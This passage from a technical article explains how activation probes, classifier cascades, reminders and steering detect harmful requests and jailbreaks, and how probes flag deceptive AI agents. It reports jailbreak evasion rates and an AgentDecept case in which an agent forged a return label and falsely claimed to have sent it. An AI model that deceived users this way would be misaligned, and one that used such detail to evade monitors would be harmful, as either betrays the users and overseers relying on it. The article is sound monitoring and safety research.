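| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Requests disguised by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe was trained only on short prompts but still worked on long ones. It did worst on requests that another model had disguised, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They describe their best probes as comparable to Flash at a tiny fraction of the cost. Flash does slightly better on their weighted error measure, at 2.04% against 2.64%, although the uncertainty is large.

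### Sending the request to a stronger check

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade that combines a probe with a language model. The system lets a prompt through if its probe score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends prompts in between to the language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were again wide.

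The original version of Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used separate models to check the prompt and the response. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced most of this work with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe runs throughout the response, because some disguised requests become recognizable only when the model starts to answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score combines both:

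$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Monitoring a response while the model writes it creates a training problem. The labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin identically, ordinary training pushes the score for the common opening towards 50%, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the training loss at each position $t$ by

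$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With $\tau = 1$ and two positions that score −2 and 3, the weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore pays almost no penalty for a low score on a harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, a single confident alarm dominates the loss.

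In tests on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, a probe that read all the layers let through about 1.4% of jailbreaks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. Reading every layer adds little computation. The researchers estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs fewer than a million operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The separate classifiers' scores also correlated more with each other than with the probe's, which helps explain why combining a probe with a separate classifier works well.

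The table compares four versions of the system. A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Added computation (first version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One model that checks both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
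| Small model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| **Probe, then a larger model** | **3.5** | **1** | **198,000** | **0.050%** |

The probe clearly reduces computation, but it is less certain that it improves security. At the rate found for the system in the third row, 198,000 queries would turn up one or two vulnerabilities, so finding only one is not evidence that the probe made the system harder to defeat. The version with the probe has a refusal rate below the 0.38% in the original paper, but the two systems immediately before it refused slightly less real traffic.

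### Adding a reminder

Weng and colleagues used their separate measurements of attention and MLP updates to build a system called Sentinel, which adds a reminder to the prompt when the model seems likely to make a mistake. It uses two kinds of measurement, taken after the model has processed the prompt and before it produces a word. They can be summarized as a recognition score $P$ and a writing score $D$:

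$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_P|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}_P}\frac{s_l - \mu_l}{\sigma_l}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_D|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}_D}\text{RWS}_{\text{MLP}}^{(l)}$$

Here $s_l$ is the output of a harm probe on the attention update at layer $l$, before conversion to a probability. Subtracting the training mean $\mu_l$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_l$ puts the layers on a common scale. $D$ is the average refusal writing score of selected MLP updates, and $\mathcal{L}_P$ and $\mathcal{L}_D$ are the two sets of selected layers.

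Recognition and writing were both high for harmful requests that a model correctly refused, and both low for ordinary requests that it answered. Some successful jailbreaks left recognition fairly high but writing weak, while others weakened both. A guard that relies only on recognizing harm would therefore have trouble with some jailbreaks.

Sentinel works in three steps:

1. A classifier uses the values from the individual layers to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it.
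2. Depending on the prediction, the software adds a safety reminder, a reminder to be helpful, both, or nothing, after the user's request.
3. The model answers the resulting prompt.

The software can keep the stored results for the request and process only the reminder and the template tokens after it.

The table shows averages over eight models that don't reason before answering. The tests used only jailbreaks that had already succeeded and prompts that had already been mistakenly refused, so the error rates without a reminder are high by design.

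| Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | Ordinary requests refused | Mistaken refusals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 95.97% | 0.00% | 88.73% |
| Safety reminder every time | 30.45% | 2.90% | 85.24% |
| Helpfulness reminder every time | 68.22% | 0.00% | 59.95% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.58% | 1.08% | 92.53% |
| Sentinel, recognition only | 39.94% | 0.00% | 74.32% |
| Sentinel, writing only | 37.15% | 0.26% | 67.47% |
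| **Sentinel, both** | **35.17%** | **0.13%** | **55.72%** |

Using both kinds of measurement gave the lowest average of the three error rates, 30.34%. Llama Guard and a constant safety reminder stopped more jailbreaks, so a developer who cares mainly about jailbreaks might prefer those methods. The average also gives equal weight to three groups, though some are much more common than others in real traffic.

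Even a reminder to be helpful cut successful jailbreaks by more than a quarter, so some of the benefit may come from placing any extra text after the request. The tests also left out harmful requests that the models had already refused, so the table would not show that a wrongly chosen helpfulness reminder could turn some of those refusals into answers.

### Steering the model

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built an early system that uses one reading to control a later intervention. To spare harmless requests, their method adds a refusal vector only if the activation at an earlier layer meets a condition:

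$$h'^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + f\big(s^{(k)}\big)\,\alpha\,v^{(l)}$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ measures how closely the activation at layer $k$ aligns with a vector for harmful prompts. The function $f$ is 1 if $s^{(k)}$ falls on the harmful side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. The refusal vector for layer $l$ is $v^{(l)}$, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. For Hermes 2 Pro, a 32-layer model, the researchers used an automatic search to choose layer 7 for the check, a relative depth of 0.22, and chose the steering layers by hand. Checking this early leaves most of the network available for steering.

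They tested the method on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows refusal rates.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The condition is clearly selective on these prompts, but the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from Alpaca, so the check may partly respond to that dataset's style.

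Once the condition is met, the method also adds the refusal vector in every later pass. Repeating the addition matters because the effect of a single one can fade before it reaches the output, as happened when Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction once in Sarvam-30B.

### Why a clear reading can be a poor place to intervene

A probe needs only one place where the information is available, while an intervention has to change what later layers use. If the same information is available elsewhere, changing one copy may have little effect. Weng and colleagues found that probes could read harm from attention updates in early layers, but replacing one of those updates at the end of the prompt had little effect on the final evidence for refusal. Replacements in middle and later layers had more effect. One likely reason is that after an early replacement, the tokens of the request still carry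 the information, so attention in later layers can bring it in again.

Harm is harder to read from MLP updates than from attention updates, but replacing MLP updates in the later layers moved the model towards or away from refusal as expected. Attention is therefore the better place for developers to detect harmful requests, but they have more reason to try later MLPs if they want to change the response.

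A reading can also come too late in the network. A probe at the last layer may predict the response very well, but no layers remain to turn a corrected judgement of harm into a refusal. Steering there can only directly change the scores of possible next words.

Fine-tuning a model avoids having to choose where to intervene at run time. *HARC* fine-tunes a model to link its harmfulness and refusal directions, both in the prompt and during the response. The aim is for the model to refuse when it recognizes harm, without any intervention at run time.

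### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

When harmful requests are rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the innocent ones would raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven would be real.

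The table shows how strict the probe would have to be for most alarms to be real if it still caught 95 harmful requests. A stricter threshold would normally catch fewer.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

The harm from the 999 false alarms depends on how the service responds to them. If it blocks every flagged request, 999 innocent users get no help. Steering towards refusal has nearly the same effect when it works. A reminder is milder, because the model can still answer. In Weng and colleagues' tests, a constant safety reminder made models refuse 2.9% of ordinary requests. At that rate, they would refuse about 29 of the 999. The real number would probably be higher, since innocent requests that trigger a probe tend to sound more dangerous than average.

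A second check reduces the problem most directly. Suppose it flags 90% of the harmful requests that reach it and 5% of the innocent ones. The service then blocks about 86 harmful requests and 50 innocent ones, and the second check needs to run on only 1,094 requests instead of 100,000. However, nine or ten harmful requests that the probe caught now get through. The second check also has to judge the hardest innocent requests well, because the probe has already let the easy ones through.

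Anthropic's system follows this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues ran it alongside real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, but the complete system marked only 0.05% for refusal. The probe can flag this much because a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computation.

False alarms also fall unevenly on users. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions. To choose a threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, but one on a security question less than half as heavily. This protects most users, but would interrupt security professionals far more often. The probe on Claude also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

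### When the readout predicts a lie

The false-alarm problem is worse for deception, because current probes catch fewer cases at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept*, published in October 2026, tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications. Each of its 477 tasks puts the agent under pressure, such as a corrupted file or an instruction from an apparent authority. A language model then compares the agent's report with the record of what it did. Across the nine models, the share of judged runs that were deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

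The table shows results for a probe that detects explicit false claims and for a detector that raises an alarm if any of the three probes (for false claims, concealment or evasive wording) crosses its threshold.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three kinds | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

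An AUROC of 0.979 is compatible with such a low detection rate because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds. A detector that caught nothing until its false-positive rate reached 1%, and everything after that, would still have an AUROC of 0.99. The sample is also small. Of the 37 positive runs, 18.9% is seven and 56.8% is 21, so different outcomes in a few runs would change these rates considerably.

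The false-positive rate is per turn, not per run, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms at different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs, and a 5% rate would flag 56%. False alarms within a run are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but catching all 37 deceptive runs would still mean stopping many honest ones.

The experiment also doesn't test intervening early, because Gemini models produced the runs and the researchers later replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to obtain activations. *AgentDecept* leaves intervention to future work. Li and colleagues' detector gave some warning from an agent's earlier steps but also raised many false alarms.

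Even a reliable warning would be harder to act on than a warning about a harmful request.

| | Harmful request | Coming lie |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest useful reading | often the end of the prompt | sometimes only after the agent meets an obstacle |
| Independent check | another model can read the request | requires tool records or another source of the truth |
| Default response | refuse | depends on what is false |
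| Effect of blocking | withholds harmful help | withholds the lie but doesn't supply the truth |

A standard refusal is an acceptable response to nearly any harmful request, but not an adequate substitute for a false report, because the user still needs to know what happened. In one *AgentDecept* task, the user asks an agent to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

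If a probe had given a warning before the second agent sent its email, the software could have paused the tool call and shown the user the failed attempt to read the attachment. If the warning had come only while the agent was writing its report, the software could still have compared the report with the record of tool calls and told the user that the label was not genuine. An honest agent flagged by mistake would pass the same comparison, so the user would get a correct report after a short delay.

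For a factual question there may be no such record. The developer could ask the model again in different words, look for an outside source, or warn the user that the answer may be unreliable. The developer could instead steer the model towards honesty, but in Li and colleagues' test steering also made some honest runs deceptive. Checking the answer against other evidence doesn't carry that risk, so it is a better first response while probes still raise many false alarms.
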